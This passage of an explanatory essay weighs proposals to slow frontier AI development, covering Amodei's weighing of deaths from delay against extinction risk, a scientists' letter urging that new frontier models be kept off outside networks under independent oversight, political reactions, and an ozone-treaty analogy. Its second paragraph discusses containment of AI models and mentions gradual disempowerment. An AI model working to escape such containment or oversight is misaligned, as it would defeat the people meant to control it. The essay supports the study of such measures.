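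Amodei considers a full stop to AI development both infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he doesn't want to give up its medical benefits. About 60 million people die each year, and if AI could soon prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. A cut of 0.075 percentage points in the chance that all 8 billion people die would save the same number of lives on average. If we ignore future generations and every outcome short of death, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts that risk by more than 0.075 points. It probably would if researchers used the year well and every major developer joined in, but it might not if careful developers waited while careless ones caught up.

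According to CNA, the signatories of the scientists' letter want companies to keep new frontier models away from outside networks at first, under independent oversight, but they don't ask for a delay. Their proposal is the easiest of the four to carry out, since engineers already know most of what it requires. It would also give researchers a shared record of how containment fails, which they now lack. Like any containment, it would do nothing about gradual disempowerment.

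Whether AI development slows may depend more on politics than on the merits of slowing it. Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies have asked for the means to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed Amodei's call. But Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that President Trump rejected the call and that China's *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

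In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, Nicolas Miailhe, who runs a forum on AI safety diplomacy, offers a more hopeful precedent. In 1985 governments agreed on a convention about the ozone layer that set no binding limits. Scientists announced the ozone hole less than two months later, and governments agreed on a binding treaty in 1987. But the ozone layer could still recover after scientists found the damage, and companies could develop substitutes for the chemicals that caused it, whereas nobody expects a substitute for superintelligence.

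Miailhe wants a slowdown to buy time for building ways to detect secret development, assess dangerous capabilities and monitor incidents. But rivals will hesitate to slow down until they can detect cheating, so at least some of this research has to come before the slowdown. That research would be just as useful to supporters of a permanent ban as to supporters of a 90-day wait.
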